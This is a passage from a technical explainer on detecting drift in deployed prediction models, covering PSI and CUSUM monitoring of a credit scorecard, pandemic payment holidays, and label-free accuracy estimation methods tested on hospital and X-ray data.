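| D | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

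The products add up to about 0.135. A band that shrinks has a negative difference and a negative logarithm, so no product is below zero and changes in different bands can't cancel out. PSI also doesn't show whether borrowers have become riskier or safer. If band A had grown to 30 percent and band E had shrunk to 10, PSI would still be 0.135, although the borrowers would have become safer.

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and these limits to a 1994 book by Lewis, who gave the limits in an example and did not derive them from a statistical test. Banks have used them ever since. In the United States, a high PSI can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal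 Reserve, according to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018).

The lender's 0.135 therefore calls for an investigation, which should start with how the change affects expected defaults. With the new mix, the scorecard predicts that 6 percent of borrowers will default, or 60 out of 1,000. If borrowers in each band still default at the predicted rate, that total will be correct. The finance department needs to know about the extra ten defaults, but the model is no worse than before.

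### Why 0.1 means different things to different lenders

Even when nothing has changed, two samples of borrowers will differ a little by chance, so PSI is almost never exactly zero. Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out how large it should be in that case, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, confirmed the result by simulation. With n borrowers in the original sample, m in the current one and B bands, PSI roughly follows

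(1/n + 1/m) × a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom

The chi-square distribution describes sums of squared random errors, and its average equals its degrees of freedom. If the lender built its scorecard on 10,000 borrowers, an ordinary month of 1,000 loans should have a PSI of about 4 × (1/10,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.004. The PSI would exceed 0.01 in only one month in twenty, so chance can't plausibly explain 0.135.

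At a small branch with 50 loans a month, the PSI would average 0.08 even with no real change, and it would be 0.135 or higher in about one month in seven. With ten bands instead of five, the average would be 0.18, which is high enough to require an investigation under the customary limits.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often PSI reaches 0.25, the level at which a bank may rebuild its model. They simulated a population that had not changed and one that had changed moderately, with a true PSI of 0.1.

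| Borrowers | No change, 5 bands | No change, 10 bands | Moderate change, 5 bands | Moderate change, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

They count the low figures in the bottom row as a failure to detect the change. That seems a little unfair to Lewis, since a limit of 0.25 isn't supposed to fire at 0.1. The real problem is in the top row, where a bank with 50 borrowers and ten bands would have grounds to rebuild a good model almost one time in four. Potgieter and colleagues cite reports from three South African banks that do have some portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers.

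The choice of bands also changes PSI for the same borrowers. If the lender reported only band E and everyone else, their shares would go from 20 and 80 percent to 30 and 70 percent. PSI would be 0.054, and nobody would investigate. Very narrow bands may contain no current borrowers, which leaves PSI undefined. If a lender wants to use the chi-square result, Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected borrowers in every band and at least 400 borrowers in each sample.

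With a million borrowers, a significance test would flag changes too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first decide how large a shift it can tolerate, but their suggested formula makes the tolerance smaller as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal bands, a shift of about 31 people in each band of 500 is enough for a red warning. A tolerance stated in expected defaults would be easier to defend, since the lender knows what a default costs.

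### Summer: defaults double and PSI is zero

The lender leaves the comparison website, and by April each band holds 20 percent again. Then rents and energy bills rise. Borrowers look the same on paper, but their risk climbs over the spring. By July it has doubled in every band, to 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 percent.

Every difference in the PSI formula is now zero, so PSI is zero. Of 1,000 borrowers, 100 will default instead of 50. Bands C, D and E all have an average risk of 10 percent or more, so the lender should, by its own rule, be refusing most of the people it accepts. This is concept drift, and comparing scores or inputs with the original sample cannot reveal it.

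AUC barely changes, as in the recession example in the first section. It goes from 0.67 to 0.68 if borrowers in the same band count as ties.

Something similar happened with real loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 135,000 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,000 from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities no longer matched the default rate. Shifting all the probabilities by the same amount on the log-odds scale removed much of the error, but this correction used the 2016 default rate, which a lender in 2016 did not yet know. The researchers could not identify the cause from the data, and their tests would have missed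 subtler changes in how attributes relate to default.

### Adding up small deviations

The lender's best early evidence is missed payments, but early signals are often diluted by unrelated causes. Normally, 3 percent of new borrowers miss at least one of their first three payments. Suppose 2 percent of new borrowers miss one because they forgot or gave the wrong bank details, and 1 percent because they are in financial trouble. If financial trouble doubles, the total rises only from 3 to 4 percent.

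A manager could set a fixed limit and investigate any month that is more than 1.5 points above normal. That would catch a sudden jump, but each month's comparison ignores all the earlier ones. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced a chart that accumulates the evidence, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + deviation − k)

S starts at zero. Each month the lender adds the latest deviation from normal and subtracts a small allowance, k, so S tends to fall in a stable period. If the total is negative, the lender resets it to zero so that a run of good months can't hide a later problem. An alarm goes off when S passes a threshold, h.

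The usual choice for k is half the smallest lasting shift the user wants to catch quickly. The lender chooses h = 2 and k = 0.3, which suits a shift of 0.6 points.

| Loans made in | Three payments due by | Missed a payment | Deviation (points) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | July | 3.2% | 0.2 | 0 |
| May | August | 3.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| June | September | 3.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| July | October | 4.1% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
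| August | November | 4.0% | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The alarm comes in November, the fifth month. The fixed limit of 1.5 points never triggers an alarm, because no single month reaches it. Twelve-month outcomes for the July loans will not be complete until the following July.

The alarm was triggered by 188 missed payments where the lender expected 150. That's enough to act on, but not enough to say how far defaults have risen. The lender could rule out a fault in its payment system, then send borderline applicants to loan officers while it looks for the cause. Statistical methods can also estimate the model's accuracy before outcomes arrive, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold after a change like this one.

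### Faster alarms and false alarms

With 1,000 loans a month and a normal rate of 3 percent, chance alone moves the monthly figure by about 0.54 points in a typical month (one standard deviation). Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, gives a formula for the average time until a false alarm, from which one can work out the lender's options:

| h | Alarm in the example | Average time to a false alarm |
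|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 4 | about 3 years |
| 2 | month 5 | about 30 years |
| 3 | month 6, if the deviation stays at 1.0 | about 240 years |

Lowering h from 2 to 1 brings the alarm one month sooner but makes false alarms about nine times as frequent. For a single scorecard, either setting is reasonable. A lender with 40 such charts would get a false alarm roughly every nine months with h = 2 and every month with h = 1, so it would need to consider how many alarms its staff can handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives a common starting point of half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h. The lender's settings are close to these.

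The fixed limit of 1.5 points would also produce a false alarm about once in 30 years, which makes the comparison with h = 2 fair. If missed payments rose by 0.6 points and stayed there, the CUSUM chart would take about 7 months to fire on average, and the fixed limit would take about 21. Many users run both. The fixed limit is faster for a sudden rise of 2 points because it fires at once, while S reaches only 1.7 in the first month, which is below h = 2.

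These figures assume that one month's chance error is unrelated to the next. In practice, one bad month often follows another for harmless reasons, such as a bank holiday that delays payments across two batches. Bourazas gives an example in which moderate correlation between successive readings shortens the average time to a false alarm from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each month from the previous ones and chart only the prediction errors.

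### January: the back-test passes

In January the lender gets its first complete outcomes of the year, for loans made the previous January. It expected 50 defaults and finds 52, so the scorecard passes its back-test two months after the alarm. Both results are correct, because the back-test covers people who borrowed before living costs rose. A manager who relies on the back-test alone will wrongly dismiss the alarm.

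A back-test also needs enough loans. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example of 100 customers with an average risk of 5 percent, where an accurate scorecard predicts five defaults. Even if every probability were right, chance would produce eight or more defaults about one time in eight. With 1,000 loans, the July total of 100 defaults against 50 expected leaves no real doubt that the predicted probabilities were too low.

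Before the year is up, the lender can compare how many July borrowers have defaulted after six months with how many earlier borrowers had defaulted by the same point. It can also run a CUSUM chart on the model's calibration. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so it works even if an outside company built the model and keeps its formula secret.

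Once the July outcomes are in, the lender can easily correct the predictions. Franck and colleagues describe miscalibration with two numbers, one that multiplies the odds and one that stretches or compresses the scale, and the lender needs only the first. Multiplying every borrower's odds of default by 2.15 gives predicted rates of 2.1, 6.2, 10.2, 13.9 and 17.5 percent, very close to the true ones. A single multiplier would not be enough to correct structural drift.

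### People the lender refused

The lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, however long it waits. If the scorecard is too optimistic about a group, the lender accepts them and the defaults show up in its back-test. The back-test can't reveal that the scorecard is too pessimistic when the lender has turned away the people who would have repaid.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures how misleading it can be to test a model only on accepted loans. In a simulation with strict selection, a test on accepted borrowers suggested a default rate of 1.4 percent among the people a new model would accept. On a representative sample of applicants, the rate was 21 percent. The paper also uses a rare set of real loans that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random. Estimates of AUC that ignored refused applicants were typically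 off by 0.12 on these loans.

Random approval is the most direct remedy. The lender could accept 200 randomly chosen applicants a year whose predicted risk averages 15 percent. It would expect about 30 of them to default and could estimate the group's true default rate to within about 5 percentage points. The lender would lose money on the defaults, and the test would also harm some borrowers, because it would give loans to people the lender expects to struggle.

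Reject inference is cheaper. The lender guesses the outcomes of refused applicants and adds some of them to the training data. On the Monedo data, the best method raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, while treating every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668. Kozodoi and colleagues found correcting the evaluation more promising. Their method gives each refused applicant a probability of default, repeatedly draws possible outcomes, and averages the results for accepted and refused applicants together. This cut the typical error in the AUC estimate from 0.12 to 0.01.

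The probabilities for refused applicants can come from the existing scorecard. In simulations, the corrected evaluation beat one based only on accepted loans, even when those probabilities were badly wrong. But if risk had doubled across the whole population, the scorecard's error would carry over into the correction, so the correction can't replace a few real outcomes from randomly approved loans.

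Overrides complicate the correction. If an officer refuses an applicant because of a court judgment that the scorecard doesn't use, the refused group differs from the accepted one in a way that the model's data don't show. This is another reason to record why officers overrule the model. But the lender can still calculate PSI for all applicants, including those it refused, because they all fill in the same form.

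### Payment holidays in the pandemic

The monitoring described so far assumes that a missed payment means the same thing every month, which stopped being true in 2020. That March, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat customers, issued guidance that let borrowers suspend payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, described the terms in a decision on a complaint about the bank Halifax. Customers could ask for two three-month deferrals, and lenders would not report the missed payments to credit reference agencies, the companies that keep people's credit files.

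This was sensible, because a temporary lockdown could otherwise have damaged people's credit records for years. But a borrower could lose half their income, stop paying a mortgage for six months and still have the same credit file. A scorecard that relied on the file would give that person a healthy score. The outcome data had the same gap, because someone on a payment holiday could not miss a payment. A back-test could therefore find fewer defaults than expected just as borrowers' finances were getting worse.

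A CUSUM chart would not have helped. Suppose payment holidays had begun with the invented lender's fourth batch and pushed early missed payments down to 1 percent, a deviation of −2 points. S would have fallen from 0.9 to zero, and the reset would have erased the evidence from the first three months.

Schraer (2020), in *Payment holidays may hurt mortgage application chances via the back door*, reported for the consumer site MoneySavingExpert that many lenders used other information as well as credit files to assess new applicants. This was sensible for lenders but an unwelcome surprise to customers who had heard that a payment holiday would not affect their credit score.

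Which?'s *Will a coronavirus payment holiday impact your credit score* (2020) describes FCA proposals under which payment holidays up to 31 January 2021 would not count as missed payments on a credit record, but lenders could report the "tailored support" that followed. By the end of December 2020, according to the FCA's *Coronavirus linked forbearance*, about 300,000 customers had been unable to resume payments or had needed more help when a deferral ended. A payment holiday was a sign of possible trouble but not proof of it, so counting every one as a default would also have been wrong. A lender could have shown payment holidays on a separate line in its monitoring, next to missed payments.

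### What banks and later studies found

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. Around 35 percent reported a negative effect on model performance, according to Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*. They think the likely cause was large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (relief for borrowers who can't pay), which meant banks had to recalibrate both machine learning and traditional models. Only 16 percent of banks reported more money or staff for their existing applications, and about as many reported less.

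The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports results from 26 banks, which held about 88 percent of UK bank assets. 35 percent of them is about nine banks. The survey covered every use of machine learning, including fraud detection and customer service, and didn't measure how much worse the models had become. The Bank concluded that models need more continuous monitoring.

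The other banks' credit models may have got worse without the banks knowing it yet. A loan made in April 2020 was four months old at the time of the survey, and the borrower might have been on a payment holiday for most of that time. Banks could see that inputs had changed, but nobody had twelve-month outcomes for loans made in the pandemic.

In later data from the United States, little of the shock reached the default records. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) groups mortgages by the year they began. Unemployment reached 14.8 percent in 2020, yet 0.68 percent of the 2020 loans and 1.00 percent of the 2021 loans defaulted, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 percent of loans from the earlier years used to develop the models. House prices were booming, unemployment fell within months, and federal relief changed how lenders recorded borrowers in trouble. Relief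 prevented some defaults and kept others out of the records, and the default rate alone can't separate the two effects.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) found that measures of different kinds of shift in Brazilian credit data stopped moving together after March 2020. The paper tentatively attributes this to relief such as longer payment intervals and lower interest rates.

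The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was a harsher test of credit scores. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found that standard US scores ranked borrowers much less accurately in those years, although its own model held up. The paper also points out that these scores only rank people against each other, so they can't forecast a rise in defaults across the whole population. A lender whose AUC stayed steady through 2020 therefore learned little about how its scorecard would perform in a recession without payment holidays.

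Lenders can measure how much of their data is affected by forbearance and similar relief. For US mortgages that began in the first quarter of 2020, codes for such relief appeared in 7.2 percent of the payment histories that the models used as inputs. For loans that began in 2021, the share was about 0.5 percent. A lender that tracked this figure each month would know which back-tests to distrust and roughly when it could rely on them again.

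## Methods that estimate accuracy before outcomes are known

The invented lender's alarm went off in November, months after its borrowers had become riskier, because only missed payments could trigger it. Researchers and software companies have built methods that estimate a model's accuracy on the day it makes its predictions, using only the new inputs, the model's scores and old cases with known outcomes. Some of these estimates are good, but all depend on an assumption that the same data can't test.

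### What inputs alone can't reveal

The lender's July borrowers had the same recorded characteristics as earlier ones, but 100 of them would default instead of 50. A monitor that receives only inputs and scores gets the same numbers whether 50 or 100 borrowers will default, so it can't detect the increase.

The general proof is short:

1. Let P(X), the mix of inputs, be the same in worlds A and B. Let P(y | X), the chance of each outcome for a given input, differ, so that the model is accurate in A and inaccurate in B.
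2. The model's scores depend only on the inputs, so they have the same distribution in both worlds. The old labelled cases are also the same.
3. The alarm depends only on the inputs, the scores and the old cases. It is therefore exactly as likely to go off in A as in B.

A monitor with a 5 percent false alarm rate in A will detect the decline in B only 5 percent of the time, no matter how many inputs it collects.

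Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that, in general, working out a model's accuracy on new data without labels is as hard as finding the best possible model for that data. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) also treats such estimates as feasible only with additional constraints. This limit does not apply to the lender's missed payments, because they are early outcomes, not inputs.

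Each method therefore needs something to stay true after deployment.

| Method | What it does | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Averages the model's own probabilities of being right | The probabilities still match observed frequencies |
| Thresholded confidence | Counts cases above a confidence cut-off | The share above the cut-off still equals the share the model gets right |
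| Reweighting | Gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones | The same inputs still carry the same chance of each outcome |
| Disagreement | Measures how often other plausible models would answer differently | Correct answers for given inputs haven't changed, and disagreement rises where the model fails |
| Counterfactual testing | Repeats observed changes on old cases with known outcomes | Someone has identified the changes that matter |

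### Averaging the model's confidence

Take a model that gives four cases probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and answers "yes" at 0.5 or above. It answers yes to the first three. If it is calibrated, those answers have a 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 chance of being right. The fourth answer is "no", which has a 0.7 chance of being right. Expected accuracy is

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.75

The same probabilities can be used to estimate other measures, such as sensitivity. On average, the model should find 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 true positives and miss 0.3, so its estimated sensitivity is roughly 2.3 ÷ 2.6, or 88 percent.

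With four cases, the real accuracy could easily be 50 or 100 percent by chance. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, it would fall within about 2.6 percentage points of the estimate 95 percent of the time. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) derives intervals of this kind. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, the simple average often beat more complicated estimators, though the best method depended heavily on the situation.

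If the true chance of a "yes" outcome now falls by half for everyone, to 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, the estimate stays at 75 percent because the inputs and scores are unchanged. Real accuracy is (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.85) ÷ 4, or 50 percent. The lender would have the same problem in July, when it would estimate that 95 percent of borrowers will repay but only 90 percent will. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that some methods can follow a change if it is smooth and gradual, an assumption that fails when concept drift is abrupt.

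Calibration can also fail when only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the scorecard predicts a 6 percent default risk for both employed and self-employed borrowers, but their real default rates are 3 and 9 percent. While the groups are equally common, the prediction is right on average. If the self-employed grow to 80 percent of borrowers, the real overall rate rises to 7.8 percent, although neither group has become riskier. In this case the lender can correct the estimate by reweighting old records to match the new mix. Counting each past self-employed borrower 1.6 times and each employed one 0.4 times gives a default rate of 7.8 percent.

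Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, offer a method for cases where the inputs shift but the risk attached to each input doesn't. Three of the four work at NannyML, a monitoring company. Calibration may also need correcting separately for each class the model can predict. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) does this and gets better accuracy estimates, especially when some classes were rare in the training data.

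Average thresholded confidence, a method Garg and colleagues published in 2022, doesn't need the confidence scores to be true probabilities. If a model got 900 of 1,000 old cases right, the user picks the confidence level that exactly 900 of the 1,000 exceeded. If only 840 of the next 1,000 cases exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 84 percent. The method still works when a model is too confident by a steady amount, but it would have missed the lender's problem in July, when no score moved.

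### Measuring disagreement between plausible models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases, where the training data determine the answer, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement is a sign that the training data only partly support the deployed model's answer. Measuring it has an advantage over ordinary drift detection, because a change in inputs shouldn't matter if all the plausible models still give the same answers.

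*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a three-stage monitor called D3M.

The first step is to train a neural network whose last layer produces a distribution of possible scores for each case instead of one score. The deployed model's answer is the average of that distribution, and random draws from it give alternative answers.

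Next, the method builds a baseline from cases that resemble the training data. It draws a batch of, say, 50 cases and generates 5,000 alternative sets of answers to them. It counts how many answers in each set differ from the deployed model's and keeps only the largest of the 5,000 counts. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how large this maximum normally is.

After deployment, they do the same with each new batch and raise an alarm if its largest disagreement exceeds the 90th percentile of the baseline. If that percentile is 16 cases out of 50 and a new batch reaches 19, the alarm goes off. When nothing has changed, about 10 percent of batches should still set off the alarm. The hospital doesn't need to store the training data, which may be private, and the calculation can run on a small computer.

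In practice, D3M is closer to a confidence-based method than its name suggests. It draws each answer in an alternative set separately, so at the ordinary setting, if the model is 90 percent sure about a patient, about one alternative in ten will disagree. A model that is confidently wrong will therefore produce little disagreement.

### What the D3M proofs cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised D3M, which searches through every model with a low enough error on the training data. The proofs cover yes-or-no questions and assume that the correct answer for any given input stays the same, which excludes concept drift.

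Under those conditions, a shift that doesn't increase disagreement sets off an alarm barely more often than the chosen rate, and the excess shrinks quickly as the training set grows. If the largest disagreement rises, the monitor detects it with high probability once the batch is big enough. But some harmful shifts don't raise the largest disagreement above its level on old data, and the monitor then detects them hardly more often than it raises false alarms, whatever the batch size. This is more likely with a badly trained model, because plausible alternatives already disagree with it a lot on familiar cases.

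The proofs also don't establish that an alarm means accuracy has fallen. The theory defines a harmful shift as one that increases disagreement with some plausible model, and half of a lemma is meant to show that this implies a real loss of accuracy. That half requires the disagreement rate to rise by more than twice the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. This can never happen, because the inputs on which two models disagree are themselves such a set, so the rate can rise by at most the distance itself. The other half of the lemma is sound, and shows that under the stated assumptions a real loss of accuracy implies that some plausible model disagrees more.

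### What D3M detected

The experiments test D3M on three benchmarks with a known drop in accuracy. The first uses heart disease records, with Cleveland and Hungary for training, and Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach for testing. The second, CIFAR-10, is a collection of small photographs with a newer test set. The third, Camelyon17, has images of lymph node tissue from different hospitals. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M detected the drop.

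| Cases per batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Detection is very good with 200 cases but unreliable with 20. The heart disease figures also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did better than D3M in six of the nine comparisons at batch sizes of 10, 20 and 50, but it needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

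Two choices by Nguyen and colleagues make these results look better than a hospital should expect. They counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10 percent on unused familiar data, and kept starting new runs until they had ten that qualified. This is defensible because a hospital could run the same check before launch, but the table doesn't show how often runs failed it. More importantly, they tuned D3M's settings partly for the highest detection rate on each benchmark, which a hospital can't do for a decline that hasn't happened yet.

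Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on records from GEMINI, an Ontario hospital dataset, with more than 200,000 patients in seven hospitals. The model predicted death within 14 days. When they trained it on older records and ran it on each half-year up to the end of 2021, its performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, while they report that several monitors based on the distance between old and new inputs raised many. This is the best evidence for the method, because a hospital using one of those other monitors would have repeatedly investigated a model that had hardly got worse.

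The test of a harmful shift was much easier. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52, 0.8 percent of whom died, received growing numbers of patients over 85, 7.8 percent of whom died. Its performance dropped, and every monitor detected the change when it was large, but checking the patients' average age would have revealed it too.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than competing methods and sensitive to its settings, so it needs more tuning before launch. Users also choose the batch size. A small batch gives an earlier warning, but its noise can add to alert fatigue.

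### Checking constantly without adding false alarms

A monitor with a 10 percent false alarm rate gives about five false alarms a year if the hospital checks weekly, and about 36 if it checks daily. Sequential tests prevent frequent checks from adding false alarms in this way. One version is the confidence sequence, which *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) defines as a series of lower and upper bounds that contain the true values at every time step with high probability. An ordinary 95 percent interval is designed to contain the true value at only one planned check.

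A betting account shows how such a guarantee is possible. The account starts at 1, and an expert checks some of the model's answers each day. Every wrong answer multiplies the balance by 1.5 and every right one by 0.944. If the model is still 90 percent accurate, the balance stays level on average, because 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 ≈ 1. An account that starts at 1 and is fair in this sense has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the balance after every case and raise an alarm at 20, with a lifetime false alarm risk of at most 5 percent. If accuracy is 85 percent from the start, the account reaches 20 after roughly 250 checked cases on average.

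This method is slow to detect a decline that follows a long good period. After 1,000 cases at 90 percent accuracy, the account will typically have shrunk to about 0.00002. If accuracy then fell to 85 percent, an alarm would take more than 1,100 further cases. The hospital could restart the account each year and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm per year. The lender's CUSUM chart resets much more often, so it detects declines quickly but is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

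A sequential test controls how often people can look at the data, but it can't reveal errors that the data don't contain. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, describe a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks a model's risk once its real errors are known. A later method by Amoukou and colleagues uses a second model to predict which cases have large errors, and monitors their number. This method can start before outcomes arrive, but its alarms are only as reliable as the predicted errors.

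### Repeating a change on old cases

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues start from a problem that most of these methods ignore, which is that the same change in inputs can come from a change in people's behaviour or from a broken data feed. Their example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls because users have lost interest, more of them will leave. If it falls because the software failed to match users to their listening records, users are no more likely to leave, but the model receives wrong inputs.

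They compared two existing methods on this example. Reweighting assumes that the users have changed. Optimal transport pairs current users with past ones and carries over the past users' outcomes, which suits cases where the records have a fault. They scored each method by its average error in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of "yes" predictions that are correct.

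| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well on the kind of change it assumes and worse than doing nothing on the others.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on old cases with known outcomes. They use entries in technical logs, such as a flag showing that a match failed, to find which inputs are faulty, and damage the old data in the same way and at the same rate. Then they reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault didn't touch. They run the model on these altered cases and compare its answers with the known outcomes. Running the test again with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would help.

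On loans from LendingClub with simulated missing data, assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 6.7 percentage points. The combined method reduced the average error to 1.5 points. For F1, assuming no change was slightly better than the combined method. Across the datasets and types of fault, the combined method usually gave the smallest error.

The estimates of what each repair would do may be the most useful part for a team with too few engineers to investigate every alert. In a twelve-week demonstration on the streaming data, one failed match affected many rows in week 6 but hardly hurt the model, while a changed payment code hurt it more. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening data would have slightly lowered F1. The method would have suited the Equifax error well because the error began on a fixed date. Once someone had noticed the code change, staff could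 have run the faulty code on old credit files to see how it changed the scores.

In week 8 of the demonstration, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled from the week before. The researchers couldn't establish why, but the simulated faults weren't responsible, and reweighting the old users couldn't reproduce the change. The two-worlds proof shows that this kind of failure can happen.

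The experiments also assume that someone has correctly identified each fault, which takes much of the effort in a real company. When four faults occurred together and the researchers left some out, the estimates became less accurate but remained useful. Nobody has yet tested the method on a live system.

### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines a large shift that occurred naturally, unlike benchmark shifts, which researchers choose. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model for detecting 14 kinds of finding. The monitor compressed each image into 512 numbers, combined these with the model's 14 outputs, and tested whether recent images differed from earlier ones.

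The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay. The model's average AUC stayed about the same, so the alarm was false as a warning of lost accuracy, although the change in patients was real and obvious to radiologists.

The stable AUC is only partly reassuring. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so a model could miss every case of it without its score falling. Software also extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have changed how accurately it did so. In simulated shifts between hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3 percent, while scores for individual findings changed more.

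Kore and colleagues also found that the monitor's sensitivity depended little on clinical importance. It detected the change when they replaced 5 percent of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30 percent when the new patients were over 65, and they couldn't explain the difference. When they added men, the monitor never detected the change with 500 images, but with 4,000 it detected an increase of 40 percent. A small clinic might need months to take that many X-rays.

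Badea and colleagues show that a monitor can raise an alarm when a model's outputs have not changed. A neural network turns an X-ray into about a thousand internal numbers and then combines those into a few outputs. They changed the internal numbers in directions that the final step ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves, such as by blurring them or changing their brightness, the alarm rates were 97 percent for the internal monitor and 52 percent for the output monitor. The average change in the model's probabilities best indicated how much those probabilities worsened. The two X-ray models were weak and failed a quality limit the researchers had set in advance, so the experiment is better evidence about what monitors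 respond to than about any hospital's risk.

### Shifts across seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports alarms that matched drops in model performance more closely. The study used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto-area hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Its model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks, and the monitor checked for shifts in the distribution of the model's outputs.

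The monitor detected differences between age groups and between patients from nursing homes and other patients. It also detected a shift when a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots). It didn't detect differences between men and women, or two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to find heart damage. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but a 14-day window showed one in April 2020.

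Subasri and colleagues report that the detected shifts lowered performance overall or in particular groups. After the changes in blood tests, AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12, a serious loss. After the move from community to academic hospitals, AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients it rose by 0.07, but a measure that gives more weight to finding the few patients who die fell by 0.26. The monitor doesn't show which group is affected, so a hospital would have to check each one after an alarm. The study also concentrates on shifts that the monitor detected, so it is weak evidence that a model is performing well when the monitor raises no alarm.

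Updating the model after each alarm reportedly raised AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving it unchanged, but this is hard to believe. AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have averaged 0.56 or less, which is close to guessing. Yet in the same study its AUC for the main groups of diagnoses was between 0.75 and 0.87. Nguyen and colleagues, using GEMINI data as Subasri and colleagues did, also found little or no loss over time in a similar model. Half-yearly averages could hide a sharp drop for two weeks in April 2020, but probably not one that lasted for most of the pandemic.

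### Asking experts to label a random sample

The direct alternative is to have experts work out the right answers for a random sample of recent cases, then count the model's errors. This measures accuracy itself, so it detects a drop caused by concept drift as readily as one with any other cause.

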